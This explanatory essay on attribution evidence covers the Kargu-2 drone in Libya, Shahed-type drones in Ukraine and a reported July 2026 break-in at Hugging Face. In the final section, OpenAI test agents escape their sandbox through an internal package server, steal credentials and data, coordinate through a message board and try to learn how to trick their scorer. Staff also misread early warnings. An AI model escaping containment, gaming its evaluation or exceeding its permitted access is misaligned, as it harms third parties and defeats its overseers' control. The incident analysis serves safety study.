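STM's chief executive, Özgür Güleryüz, denied that the company's drones attack autonomously and spoke of "a manual operator pressing a button", according to the EurAsian Times. İsmail Demir, then head of Turkey's Presidency of Defence Industries, also rejected the report. TurDef's *Demir Denies UN Report* quotes him as saying that the Turkish armed forces have an unambiguous procedure for giving the final order. The quoted statement does not cover any Libyan operators. The panel had written to Demir's agency twice during its investigation without receiving a reply, though its list does not show what the letters were about.

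STM's marketing is hard to reconcile with the denial. The company advertised "machine learning algorithms embedded on the platform" that could respond to vehicles and people, still or moving. STM (2025) announces a demonstration video in which six Kargus find a mock vehicle and a group of people, divide themselves between the two and dive. This is good evidence of what STM sells now, but weak evidence of what software a drone ran in 2020. UNIDIR's *Libya's UAV Strike Should Galvanize Efforts to Do Something About Autonomous Weapons*, a commentary from the UN's disarmament research institute, treats a manufacturer's boasts about AI and an accused party's denials as about equally credible. The difficulty extends beyond Libya. *AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research* (2024) observes that governments and makers are often vague about whether anyone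 has used the autonomous modes of loitering munitions in operations.

Independent analysts doubted the story. Jack McDonald, a lecturer in war studies at King's College London, accepted that the Kargu-2 could operate autonomously but saw no evidence in the report that it had. He also pointed out that the same fighting involved howitzers and long-range missiles, which makes it hard to attribute any death to one weapon. Ulrike Franke of the European Council on Foreign Relations questioned whether the drone had caused any casualties, and noted that loitering munitions had been used in combat for some time.

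### Who picks the target

Much of the dispute is about what it means for a drone not to need a data link. In *Un drone suicide autonome a-t-il tué de sa propre initiative en Libye*, published by Theatrum Belli, Olivier Dujardin inferred the normal procedure from STM's promotional material. The operator flies the drone from a tablet, and the software appears to recognise people and vehicles in the camera picture. Once the operator marks one, the drone follows it and dives by itself on command. The link normally stays open so that the operator can cancel the attack. If jamming cuts the link in the last few seconds, the drone still hits the target the operator chose.

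A drone working this way needs no data link in its final dive, but a person has picked the target, as with a fire-and-forget missile. The panel's word "find" implies instead that the operator would set an area and a type of target before launch, and the software would choose the particular person or vehicle.

Dujardin thought the panel had extrapolated from the manufacturer's brochure. His other argument, that the technology was not yet good enough, is less convincing, because he granted that the software could recognise a person or a vehicle, and a crude search mode needs little more than that and permission to dive. UNIDIR's commentary suggests that the drones could probably tell people from cars and buildings but could not set priorities or apply legal rules. It concludes that whether the attack amounted to autonomous warfare is "impossible to say".

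*Meaningful Human Command* (2026) notes that there is still no universally accepted test for classing a weapon as fully autonomous. The most widely cited definition, in a 2023 US Department of Defense directive, covers weapons that "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". This definition would include a drone that finds its own target, but not one that only follows an operator's choice.

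Older weapons also complicate the claim of a "first". The Israeli-made Harpy, which dates from the 1980s, can wait over an area for up to nine hours and then dive on any radar it detects. The panel recorded a Harpy among the weapons that reached the Tripoli government's side in 2020. Vincent noted that the panel had not clearly separated loitering munitions from lethal autonomous weapons, so the "autonomous" weapons it credited with helping to destroy the Pantsir systems might have included the Harpy. If the Harpy counts as autonomous, Libya was not the first case. Kallenborn replies that a radar-seeking weapon is unlikely to mistake a child for a target, while a camera-guided one might.

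### Why wreckage rarely shows the mode

Serial numbers and engine parts added at the factory helped investigators in Yemen, but the choice between remote and autonomous operation leaves no such mark. The drone uses the same airframe, camera, processor and warhead in either mode. The modes differ in software settings, radio traffic and whatever the drone stored in memory. Kallenborn told The Verge that a Kargu-2 operating autonomously "will look exactly like a Kargu-2 used manually".

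An intact image processor recovered from a Kargu-2 would not show whether the operator or the software chose the target. Investigators would be equally likely to find it in either case, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the find would not change the odds. It would show only what the drone could do. The same is true of the machine-vision modules that investigators have found in wreckage in Ukraine.

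Witnesses are little help on this point, because someone on the ground can see a quadcopter dive but not whether it is receiving commands. Dujardin points out that a witness would have needed radio interception equipment and advance knowledge of the drone's frequencies to tell.

### Records that would settle it

Four kinds of record could separate an operator's choice from the software's.

| Record | What it could show | Likely holder in 2020 |
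|---|---|---|
| Storage on the drone | Mode setting, detections and commands, with times | Whoever controlled the ground where it fell |
| Recordings of the radio link | Whether commands reached the drone during the attack | Signals units within range |
| The operator's control station | A target marked by hand, or an area and target type set in advance | The unit that flew the drone |
| The installed software version | Whether the drones in Libya could search for targets at all | STM |

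The data stored on the drone is the most direct evidence, if it survives the explosion and investigators can read it. Drones that crashed without detonating offer the best chance of recovering it. A log showing that the link was down on impact would not be enough to show that the attack was autonomous, because jamming could have cut the link after the operator had marked the target. Investigators would need to know the order of events, above all whether the drone received any command between the software detecting the target and the start of the dive.

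A recording with no radio traffic is useful only if the receiver would have picked up any signal. Distance could provide a cruder test, like the range argument at Abqaiq. Dujardin puts the Kargu-2's radio range at 5 km. A hit much farther than that from anywhere an operator could have been would suggest that the drone flew without a radio link, unless someone had set up a relay. It would not show whether the drone or its operator chose the target, since the operator might have programmed a fixed location before launch.

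Investigators could learn the most from the control station's records, because those might also identify the operator and the unit. However, an accused party can withhold or erase these records more easily than any others.

Control of the ground made investigation harder in Libya than in Saudi Arabia, where the victim held the wreckage. Haftar's forces were retreating, so most debris from attacks on them would have fallen on land soon held by the Tripoli government's forces, which were using the Kargu-2. Haftar's side might have kept some wreckage, but its liaison officer answered none of the panel's letters.

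Commanders can still be held responsible when the drone's operating mode is disputed. The law professor Hitoshi Nasu argues in *The Kargu-2 Autonomous Attack Drone* (Lieber Institute, 2021) that they answer for the weapons they use whether or not a person supervises the final attack. On his account, a commander could lawfully let such drones operate offline in an area with no civilians. But the drones must also spare soldiers who are wounded or trying to surrender, which is a serious problem when the targets are retreating. Using a drone that the commander knows cannot recognise such people may amount to an order to give no quarter, which international law forbids. To bring that charge, a prosecutor would need evidence of the drone's mode and of what the commander knew about it.

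## Shahed-type drones in Ukraine

Russian forces were clearly launching the attack drones that began arriving in Ukraine in September 2022, but Russia and Iran both denied that Iran had supplied them. The dispute was therefore about the supplier, whereas the Kargu-2's maker was undisputed and the only question was what its software had done.

The Shahed-136 is a single-use drone that flies to a preset location and explodes there. It has a triangular wing, a warhead in the nose and a propeller at the back. The Shahed-131 is a smaller version. Ukrainian forces recovered the first publicly documented wreck, marked with the Russian name "Geran-2" and the series letter "M", near the town of Kupiansk on 13 September 2022. According to *From Shahed to Geran*, a study by the Washington think tank CSIS, Russia had received its first shipment about a month earlier.

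Task & Purpose quotes the Kremlin's spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, as saying in October that "Russian equipment with Russian nomenclature is used". The drones did have Russian names, but a buyer can paint a new name on a foreign drone, so the name doesn't show who built it.

### Comparing the wreckage

The US Defense Intelligence Agency's *DIA report confirms Russia's use of lethal Iranian unmanned aerial vehicles* (2023) announced the first version of the agency's photographic comparison on 14 February. The comparison paired public photographs of drones from Ukraine with newly declassified photographs of drones from attacks on American and allied interests in the Middle East. A sceptic could object that the United States was the only source for identifying the drones in the declassified photographs as Iranian.

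The August update, the Defense Intelligence Agency's *Iranian UAVs in Ukraine* (2023), had a better reference sample, drones from an attack that Iran had publicly claimed. Iran attacked Kurdish targets in northern Iraq with missiles and drones on 28 September 2022, and the drones recovered there were Shahed-131s. Their wing stabilisers had a honeycomb filling, as did stabilisers from wreckage that fell in Ukraine that autumn. The engines were also nearly identical, including the housing, mount and wooden propeller. Because Iran had claimed the attack in Iraq, the match was evidence that Russia was flying Iranian drones.

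That comparison covers only the smaller drone. For the Shahed-136, the agency relied mainly on what Iran had shown in public, such as pictures of a military exercise in December 2021 and an engine called the MADO-550 at a trade exhibition in 2014. These references are also hard for Iran to disown, but a photograph of a parked drone does not show its inside. The agency's method was also limited because it knew what answer it expected, chose the pictures itself, and did not compare the wreckage with any other maker's drones. This mattered little in 2022 because no other state was publicly fielding the design.

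Conflict Armament Research, the private group that had taken apart the Qasef-1, reached the same conclusion without depending on American files. Its team inspected a Shahed-131, a Shahed-136 and a larger Mohajer-6 drone in Ukraine from 2 to 5 November 2022, FlightGlobal reported. The group's *Dissecting Iranian Drones Employed by Russia in Ukraine* (2022) compares them with drones the group had documented in the Middle East.

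In October, Iran's foreign ministry denied supplying drones for use against Ukraine. On 5 November the foreign minister, Hossein Amir-Abdollahian, conceded that Iran had sent Russia a small number, but said this was months before the war. The concession more or less settled who had made the drones, but left a dispute about when they were delivered. Investigators can date a delivery from the parts inside a drone, but not from the shape of its wing.

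### Reading a date code

Most chips are printed with a maker's mark, a part number and a code for when they were made. The date code is often four digits, two for the year and two for the week, so 2247 means the 47th week of 2022. If a hypothetical wreck contained chips coded 2109, 2231 and 2247, the drone could not have been finished before late November 2022, when the newest chip was made. The older codes don't narrow the range, because a chip can sit in a warehouse for years. The crash date is the latest the drone could have been finished.

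A date code on a part is strong evidence that the drone was assembled after that date, because a part cannot go into a drone before the part is made. A false code, or a repair that put a newer part into an older drone, can make this evidence misleading.

Conflict Armament Research's *Understanding the Short Life Cycle of a Shahed UAV* (2023) describes a Shahed-136 that Ukrainian forces recovered on 22 April 2023. Ten days later, the organization found a dated voltage converter from a Chinese company inside, made shortly before the drone was lost. The drone therefore could not have belonged to a batch delivered before the invasion of February 2022. The date does not show where the converter was installed, and by early 2023 Iran was also shipping drones to Russia in pieces.

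### Asking the manufacturer

Investigators also ask about the codes to trace sales from buyer to buyer. The UN panel did the same in Yemen with serial numbers, but here investigators use lot numbers, which identify production runs. Chip makers normally sell to distributors, and investigators usually cannot trace the chips beyond the distributor or the next buyer.

Chips can be hard to trace to a buyer because a lot may contain thousands of identical ones, and a chip rarely has its own serial number. A distributor that splits a lot among many customers may record how many chips each one bought but not which lot they came from. Some customers are resellers who sell in small quantities to anyone with a payment card. A reseller abroad has no duty to reply to a private investigator, and one that has supplied a sanctioned factory has good reason not to. The pressure sensors from the Abqaiq missiles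 were easier to trace because their maker could name a distributor in Iran itself.

Customs records can show the route that components took, but they seldom link a particular shipment to a particular wreck. A Ukrainian government study, summarised in the Business and Human Rights Resource Centre's *Iranian drones used by Russia in attacks on Ukraine*, found that almost all the relevant imports to Iran had come from Turkey, India, Kazakhstan, Uzbekistan, Vietnam and Costa Rica. The study also listed more than 50 electrical components from Western companies and a fuel pump made in Poland by a German company.

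Chips are poor evidence of who built a drone. Conflict Armament Research found that the drones consisted "almost exclusively" of parts from companies in Europe, the United States and Asia, according to *Ukraine war* (Liboreiro, 2022). Ukrainian military intelligence now publishes a database of 5,534 foreign components from 190 Russian weapons (DroneXL, 2026). About half the parts in the jet-powered Geran-3, a Russian drone, are from American manufacturers. The database is useful for finding the shell companies that buy the parts, because it lists many of them.

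An engine is much stronger evidence of a drone's origin than a transistor, because far fewer companies make a suitable one. In December 2022, the European Union, Britain and the United States sanctioned an Iranian company, Oje Parvaz Mado Nafar, as the supplier of Shahed engines. Four months later, Conflict Armament Research's *New Evidence Confirms Identity of Iranian Drone Engine Maker* (2023) presented physical evidence for the same conclusion.

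### Production moves to Russia

Leaked documents from Alabuga, an industrial zone in the Russian region of Tatarstan, describe Russia's plan to produce Shahed-type drones domestically. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Alabuga's Shahed 136 Warheads* (2024) describes a $1.75 billion contract with Iran for 6,000 drones. Iran would first send about 600 disassembled drones, then parts for almost 1,350 more. Alabuga would then source the internal components for the remaining 4,000 or so itself.

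The phrase "made in Russia" therefore covers several things. A drone from the first stage is an Iranian product that Russian workers assembled, and its wreckage would look much like that of a drone finished in Iran. The wreckage looks different only once the factory changes the parts or the way it builds the frame.

By July 2023 it had done both. Conflict Armament Research studied the remains of two Geran-2s and concluded that they were a new variant made in Russia, according to the encyclopedia article *HESA Shahed 136*. These are the main differences, from Defense Mirror's *Russia Localizes Production of Iranian Shahed Kamikaze Drones* and Long War Journal's *More Evidence That Russia's Making Iranian Drones*:

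| Part | Iranian-built | Russian-built |
|---|---|---|
| Airframe | "Duo-lateral" internal structure | Altered fibreglass, without that structure |
| Satellite antennas | Array from the Canadian company Tallysman | Russian Kometa array, which resists jamming |
| Warhead | Iranian | Cyrillic markings, tungsten pellets |

The Cyrillic markings are weak evidence of where the drone was made, as the name "Geran-2" was. The Kometa antenna is better evidence because Russia also uses it on its Orlan drones and glide bombs, so a Russian factory would have it available. The airframe is probably the best evidence, because changing how it is built requires new tooling and working methods, and nobody is likely to do that just to mislead an examiner.

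Iran remained part of the supply after Russia began making the drones itself. When the new variant appeared, Aviation Week's *Russia Using Domestically Produced, Iranian-Developed Attack Drones* reported Britain's defence ministry as saying that it still relied on components shipped from Iran across the Caspian Sea. In November 2025 Ukrainian forces shot down a different model, the Shahed-101, and Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine inspects Russia's new Shahed-101* reports their finding that every component was Iranian-made. Given what earlier teardowns found, this probably means the main assemblies, not every chip. A Shahed-type wreck in Ukraine can therefore come from either country, and an investigator has to open it to find out which.

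### Routes, SIM cards and cameras

A drone's parts indicate which factory made it. Evidence about its launch and its control in flight is mostly in the electronics, if they survive.

The basic Geran-2 of 2022 had no camera, so it relied on a route stored as a series of positions in its flight controller, the small computer that steers the drone. An examiner who can read that memory can recover the planned destination and turns. If the controller also logged the drone's position, the earliest entry may be close to the launch site. The planned route alone is weaker evidence of the launch site, because its first point can be some distance from the crew, and a crew can plan a detour.

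Later wrecks contained mobile-phone modems with SIM cards. Oleksandr Vysikan, chief forensic expert at a state institute in Kyiv, told the investigative project Schemes that the first cards came from the Ukrainian operator Kyivstar, followed by cards from Kazakh companies and then unmarked ones made in Russia (Militarnyi, *Russia Equips Shahed-136 Drones With Mobile Communication Modules*).

Each change of SIM card made the useful records harder for Ukraine to get. A mobile operator can look up when a card became active and perhaps who sold it. Ukrainian police can get that information from a Ukrainian operator with a legal order, but they need foreign help for a Kazakh card and will not get it for a Russian one. Whichever card the drone uses, a Ukrainian network that carries its signal can log the masts it passed. This gives a rough track over Ukraine, but only from the point where the drone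 comes into range, so it does not show the launch. The early cards also show that a part's origin may not identify the attacker, since a Ukrainian SIM card in a wreck was a sign of a Russian drone.

Some Geran-2s now have thermal cameras and modems that pass data between drones. In *Networking the Shahed*, luftlage takes this as a sign that an operator can watch the camera feed and steer. Ukrainian examiners have also removed an Nvidia Jetson Orin, a small computer suited to running AI, from an upgraded Shahed. This shows that the drone had the means to recognise things in a camera image but, as with the Kargu-2, it doesn't show who chose the target.

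| Find | What it can show | Where the missing record is |
|---|---|---|
| Flight controller | Planned route, and sometimes the actual one | In the wreck, if the memory survives |
| SIM card | Subscription, and a rough track | Mobile operators |
| Camera and modem | Somebody could have steered it | The control station |
| AI computer | It could have recognised a target | The software, if readable |

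### Akrotiri

A drone strike on a British air base in Cyprus shows how much of this can be lost. The drone hit RAF Akrotiri on the night of 1 March 2026, during the US war with Iran, and damaged a hangar used by American spy planes. Many people assumed that Iran had launched it.

Britain soon ruled out a launch from Iran. Middle East Eye's *UK says drone attack on Cyprus base was not launched from Iran* quotes an unnamed official as saying the judgement rested on the type of drone and its "range and ability". That reason is hard to check. Western Iran is roughly 1,200 km from Cyprus, and published estimates of the Shahed-136's range are well above that. Either the drone was a shorter-range type, or the ministry was also relying on something it did not disclose, such as radar tracks.

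Sir Richard Knighton, the head of Britain's armed forces, said that an "Iranian-aligned group" in Lebanon had launched the drone, according to the Kyiv Independent's *Iranian drone that struck British air base contained Russian technology, Times reports*. By 30 March the government's best assessment was that it came from Lebanon or Iraq, according to the UK Ministry of Defence's *RAF Akrotiri* (2026), a written reply to Parliament. A second reply on 29 April, the ministry's *Iran* (2026), stated that the full assessment was complete and that damage to the airframe made it impossible to identify the exact point of origin. Britain had the wreck and a laboratory, but its conclusion after eight weeks was less specific than Knighton's statement in the first week.

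The Times reported that the drone which hit Cyprus contained a Russian-made Kometa-B navigation unit, a type first seen in December 2025 in Russian drones that Ukraine had intercepted (Cyprus Mail, *Drone which hit Cyprus contained Russian technology*, 2026). Russia may have supplied the complete drone or sent units to Iran, or someone may have bought a few units. None of these would show that Russians were present at the launch. After this find, the antenna that marked a Geran-2 as Russian-built in 2023 is no longer enough to do so on its own.

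In the Baltic states, the problem was a false story rather than the wreckage. Re:Baltica's *How Russian Propaganda Fabricated a Drone Attack Narrative* (2026) describes how pro-Kremlin Telegram channels presented drone incidents there as proof that the Baltic governments were helping Ukraine. The large channel MASH then falsely claimed that those governments had "officially opened" their airspace, and Russian state television repeated the story.

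### Copies

In the 1980s, the German company Dornier developed a drone similar in shape to Iran's later Shahed (StratNews Global, *Drone war where everybody is copying from everybody else*). The United States has since modelled its LUCAS drone on the Shahed-136. American forces first used the LUCAS in combat in the strikes on Iran of 28 February 2026, and Iran answered with Shaheds against the US Fifth Fleet's headquarters in Bahrain (Small Wars Journal, *Shahed vs Clone*, 2026), so both sides were flying drones with much the same outline.

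Invented numbers can illustrate the effect on the evidence. If every Iranian attack drone has the Shahed outline, and so does one in fifty of the drones that Iran's opponents might send, a witness's sighting of that outline has a likelihood ratio of 50 in favour of Iran or an ally. If half of the opponents' drones have the outline, the ratio falls to 2.

Iran began using the resemblance in its defence within weeks. On 15 March, ARY News' *Iran alleges US, Israel of using 'Shahed drone clones' for false-flag operation* (2026) reported that Iran's military headquarters had accused the United States and Israel of attacking countries in the region with the LUCAS so that Iran would be blamed. The evidence offered was that the drones looked like Shaheds, which cannot show whether they were LUCAS drones or real Shaheds.

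Examiners could probably distinguish between the two by dismantling a wreck. If they can tell a Russian Geran-2 from an Iranian Shahed-136, they should be able to recognise a drone designed and built in the United States, provided they can get to it. In October Iranian media published a photograph of what they said was a LUCAS shot down over Bandar Abbas. The United States had not confirmed the loss when DeCamp (2026) reported it in *Iranian Army Says It Shot Down US LUCAS Drone*. If the photograph is genuine, Iran has American parts that it could compare with other wrecks or plant, just as its opponents have pieces of Shaheds that they could plant.

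Two attacks in 2026 led to open disputes about origin. On 5 March one drone hit the airport terminal in Nakhchivan, a part of Azerbaijan that borders Iran, and another fell near a school. Two civilians were injured. Azerbaijan said the drones had come from Iranian territory. JAMnews' *Drone attack on Azerbaijan* quotes Iran's reply that it did not strike its neighbours and aimed only at its enemies' military bases. That reply stated a policy and did not address where these drones had come from. The drones' range could not help establish their origin, because even a short-range drone could have reached Nakhchivan from across the border.

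In the more serious case, drones attacked military sites in Kuwait on 26 November, including an air-defence station, and killed two Italian technicians. AFP's report that day, published in The New Indian Express as *Two Italians killed in drone attack in Kuwait* (2026), already used the description "Iranian-made". Kuwait's military said it had detected and engaged several hostile drones in its airspace, and attributed them to Iran. The next day Italy's foreign minister, Antonio Tajani, said Kuwaiti investigators had found that the drone was manufactured in Iran (bdnews24.com's *Italy says drone that killed two Italians in Kuwait was made in Iran* (2026)). Investigators could open a wreck and recognise an engine or a frame within a day, but could hardly get an answer from a component maker in that time. Tajani's reported remarks did not include the basis for the finding.

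Iran's account changed in emphasis over four days. On the day of the attack, its foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, told Tajani that Iran's forces had not launched the drone and it had not come from Iran. He offered a joint investigation with Kuwait and Italy, according to Xinhua's *Iran has no involvement in Kuwait drone attack, ready for joint investigation* (2026). On 30 November a ministry spokesman, Esmaeil Baqaei, called the attack a false flag and said Ukraine might be behind it. His reasons, reported in IANS's *'False flag operation': Iran denies involvement in Kuwait drone attack* (2026), were that some parties wanted to connect the war in Ukraine to other regions and that Ukraine had attacked an Iranian ship in the Caspian Sea earlier in the year. Both concern motive, and he gave no physical evidence.

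Kuwait's finding and Iran's denial can both be true, because an Iranian-made drone could have been launched from outside Iran on someone else's order. Tajani noted that Iran's allies in the region have such drones. Kuwait has the wreckage and whatever its radars recorded of the drones' approach, which would narrow down the possibilities. Iran has the production and delivery records that could show who received that particular drone. A joint investigation would be useful only if both sides shared this evidence.

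## The July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face

In July 2026, Hugging Face and OpenAI each held part of the evidence about one attack, and they compared what they had. Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, had detailed records of a break-in but no suspect. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, held stolen credentials that its own test agents had left behind, but had not yet connected them with the break-in.

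### What Hugging Face could see

Hugging Face made the intrusion public on 16 July. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), AI agents had broken in through the service that processes uploaded datasets, collected credentials and spread into several internal clusters over a weekend. The company fixed the vulnerability, replaced the credentials and reported the break-in to law enforcement.

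Hugging Face could already describe how the attacker worked. Thousands of small actions came from a swarm of short-lived sandboxes (isolated environments for running code), and the agents exchanged instructions and results through public web services. The software directing them looked like a tool for security research. All of this is class evidence, which would fit anyone with a capable model and a similar tool. Hugging Face wrote that the model was "still not known" and suggested that it was either a hosted model whose safeguards someone had defeated or an unrestricted open-weight one. Both guesses assumed that an outsider was misusing a model, but the company that had made the model was operating it.

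The log held more than 17,000 events, too many to read by hand. Hugging Face tried to sort them with commercial language models, but the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because the log contained real attack commands and the safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. It then switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and ran it on its own machines. This also kept the evidence, including the stolen credentials, in its custody.

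A fuller reconstruction followed on 27 July, and Schneier (2026) quotes its summary at length in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*. The reconstruction covers about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July, which Hugging Face grouped into some 6,280 clusters. Much of the evidence came from a sandbox that a third party was renting from the cloud company Modal. The agents had taken over the sandbox and ran the campaign from there. While stopping the intrusion, Hugging Face recovered some of the agents' logs from the sandbox and matched the commands in them with entries in its own platform logs. A command is well supported if it appears in the agents' logs and its effect appears in Hugging Face's logs. Because Hugging Face recovered only some of the agents' logs, 17,600 is a minimum.

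### What OpenAI could see

According to OpenAI's technical report, published in late August, the agents had been taking a test of how well the company's models could attack software, and the company had reduced the models' safeguards for it. The test was ExploitGym, a set of tasks from researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, in which an agent has to exploit a known flaw in a program. OpenAI intended the agents to have no internet access. They could install software only through Artifactory, a package store that OpenAI hosted internally. From 8 July the agents used flaws in Artifactory to reach the internet, and some of them searched Hugging Face for material about the test.

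On 17 July, the day after Hugging Face's announcement, OpenAI contacted the company as a customer to find out whether the break-in had affected OpenAI's data. At 12:03 UTC on 19 July, OpenAI's security monitoring raised an alert about unusual activity linked to Artifactory. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run and began stopping the tests that afternoon. They also found that agents had been storing stolen data in somebody's account at another company, which the report calls Organization 1. On 20 July they found Hugging Face credentials among the files from that account and contacted Hugging Face so it could replace them.

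The alert concerned agents that, by 19 July, were breaking into OpenAI's own systems. OpenAI states that this activity contributed nothing to the attack on Hugging Face. If the agents had stopped on 13 July, when Hugging Face cut off their access, OpenAI might have taken much longer to look at the files.

### The three matches

When the companies spoke on 20 July, they found three matches:

- Hugging Face had already replaced two of the credentials that OpenAI had found.
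- The network name of OpenAI's Artifactory service had turned up in Hugging Face's investigation.
- The same Organization 1 account had turned up there too.

The credentials are individual evidence, since each is a unique string, but their weight depends on where the agents got them. The agents had collected 14 user credentials from a public dataset, where any other intruder could have found them. A credential from inside Hugging Face's production systems would be much stronger evidence, because it could hardly have come from anywhere but the break-in. OpenAI's report does not specify whether the two credentials came from the dataset or the production systems. Hugging Face had also begun replacing some credentials as a precaution, so a replaced credential was not necessarily a stolen one. OpenAI concluded only that the match made it "possible" that the two companies were investigating the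 same incident.

The storage account is good evidence that both companies were following the same intruder. Its password had leaked onto the public internet, so a second intruder could have found it, but that intruder would also have had to use it against Hugging Face in the same few days. The account did not identify the intruder, because if Hugging Face had asked Organization 1 for the customer's name, it would have learned only whose password had leaked.

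The Artifactory name is the only one of the three that points to OpenAI. Few outsiders would know what a company calls an internal server, which makes a false flag less likely, though anyone who did know could have planted the name. An outsider who had broken into OpenAI could also have sent traffic through that server. The name is therefore evidence of whose network the attack passed through, not of who was directing it. The report does not state when Hugging Face noticed the name or whether the company recognised it as OpenAI's.

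The account and the credentials are not independent evidence, because OpenAI found the credentials in that account. If another thief had been keeping stolen Hugging Face credentials there, both would have matched. It is safer to count them as one piece of evidence and the Artifactory name as another.

The matches linked the two investigations, but OpenAI's step-by-step records of its agents' test runs identify the operator. On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) publicly accepted that its models were responsible. This admission is strong evidence, because a company has little reason to confess falsely to something like this.

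Published timelines still differ in places. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), which draws on OpenAI's talk at the Black Hat security conference, dates OpenAI's first contact with Hugging Face to 16 July, a day earlier than the technical report does. According to *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* (Dubach), the first full-control command that Hugging Face recovered from the Modal sandbox ran at 04:01 UTC on 9 July, whereas OpenAI's first confirmed full control came at 11:34. The earlier time is plausible because agents had shared instructions for attacking the sandbox by 03:32, and the first event OpenAI could confirm may not be the first that happened.

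### Warnings that staff misread

OpenAI's staff had seen signs of trouble well before the alert of 19 July.

| Date | What they noticed | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | Agents exchanging messages through Artifactory, and some reaching the internet without permission | OpenAI's report does not say |
| 27 June | Agents scanning the internal network during an ExploitGym run, and using Artifactory as a message board | On-call staff advised that the run need not stop |
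| 4–5 July | Artifactory crashed, and responders found an unauthorised user account and other signs of a takeover | Rebuilt Artifactory and blocked the known flaws; tests resumed on 7 July |

In June the responders correctly traced the activity to an ExploitGym run but misjudged its importance. OpenAI writes that the leaders responsible for incident response did not know about the message board, or grasp its significance, when the tests resumed. Agents were back on the internet the next day. The company accepts in hindsight that some early signals could have led to a faster response.

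This history, which OpenAI itself published, bears on command attribution because it shows what people at the company knew beforehand. Schneier asks why nobody is charging OpenAI under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, and compares the case to the Morris worm, an earlier experiment that escaped its lab. The warnings would help to show carelessness, but they are much weaker evidence of the knowledge or intent that the Act requires.

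### The wrong people drawn in

The Modal sandbox also led to a mistaken attribution. The program running on it was called CyberGym, the name of an older benchmark from the Berkeley researchers who made ExploitGym. On 29 July, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) cited an anonymous source who said the agent had reached infrastructure tied to CyberGym, "the project behind the ExploitGym benchmark". This suggested that the researchers' own system had been the base for the attack.

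Jingxuan He, one of the researchers, said he did not know who had set up that copy and that many copies exist (The Star, *Creator of test that OpenAI models tried to cheat sounds alarm*, 2026). Hugging Face corrected its timeline on 30 July. According to the corrected text, as Schneier quotes it, ExploitGym's maintainers "had no involvement" in running the test environment. Dubach adds that an unknown third party had deployed the program and labelled it CyberGym, and that the deployed version accepted a type of request that the researchers' own version does not.

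Anyone who installs a public program can keep its name. The label was therefore no better evidence of who ran the sandbox than the name "Geran-2" was of who built a drone. The extra type of request was better evidence because it showed that someone had altered the software.

Modal says that the program belonged to a customer who had left it open to anyone on the internet, and that Modal's platform was not compromised. Modal presumably knows who the customer is, but the customer's name would identify only the owner of a hijacked machine.

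Hugging Face also weakened its claim about what the agents took. The earlier text, preserved in *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face* by skybrian, described five datasets of "challenge solutions". In the corrected version, Hugging Face says only that the datasets' names and files "suggest a connection" to the tests.

### Which model did it

OpenAI's first statement named only one of the two models involved, the commercially available GPT-5.6 Sol. The technical report attributes most of the attack to the other, an unnamed research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent and never meant to release.

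| | Internal research model | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Access to Hugging Face | Carried out the main chain of the break-in | Repeated a known technique to run code on another server; attempts to go further failed |
| Data | Credentials, private data and source code | Small samples from two protected datasets |
| Organization 1 | Used the account for storage | Added one label to an existing repository |
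| Share of the attacking agents | About 95% | About 5% |

The shares come from *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, an outside investigation by Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), who could not rule out that a small part of the activity came from other models.

Hugging Face could not have determined from its own logs which model issued which command. Agents running on both models shared credentials and techniques through the message board, so their commands could look alike on its servers. Only OpenAI's run records link each command to a model. Leftover tools are also unreliable evidence. On 19 July, agents running on a third OpenAI model found signing keys that earlier agents had left in Artifactory's storage and used them to regain administrator access. An investigator relying on the keys alone would have attributed this access to the wrong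 model.

### The outside investigation

Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Ryan Greenblatt of the safety group Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI between 29 July and 16 August. They worked from more than 70,000 messages and files that about 1,200 agents had posted on the main message board, and from about 1,300 transcripts of individual agents' actions and written reasoning.

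To check their transcripts for gaps, they picked 100 messages at random and looked for the action that produced each one. They concluded that the transcripts covered agents responsible for well over 95% of the board's activity. Because some transcripts were incomplete, they estimated that they had a little over 90% of the activity itself.

Wijk and colleagues counted about 700 agents that took part in the attack, though Hugging Face's timeline mostly describes a single "agent". From the agents' reasoning, they inferred that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked so they could trick it into passing them. Both companies had concluded that the agents wanted to steal the test's answers, a reasonable inference from the files they took. Many of the agents' tasks were probably impossible. In OpenAI's own tests, no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and those 198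 made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the board.

As far as the evidence shows, no person ordered the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI instructed each agent to use one specified flaw in its target program, and the other orders came from agents. One agent sent roughly a tenth of all assignments on the board while it was active, and 9 of the 30 agents that investigators sampled had received work that traced back to it. Investigators could reconstruct this chain only because the agents had written to each other in readable text and OpenAI had kept the messages.

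The investigation had limits, and Wijk and colleagues list them frankly.

- **Access.** OpenAI set the period under study as 26 June to 13 July, which left out both the earlier message boards and the break-in to its own systems. It could remove non-public information from the published text, although the investigators state that it removed nothing else important to their conclusions. They could not run the main model, because OpenAI had locked it away, and they could not search OpenAI's systems themselves.
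- **Time.** For the first two visits they had only about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had chosen by searching for signs of the intrusion. The larger set arrived for the last visit.
- **Tools.** Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens (word fragments), so the investigators gave most of the reading to AI agents. These ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation. The agents overlooked a large amount of data for one early chart and invented differences between two datasets. Their summaries also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent they were reading about.

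The investigators did not catch GPT-5.6 Sol lying, but were not confident that they would have. Hugging Face had also used an AI model, GLM-5.2, to read its evidence, but that model was not involved in the incident. Having the suspect's model summarise the suspect's records is a weakness even if every summary is accurate, because nobody could read enough of the originals to confirm this.

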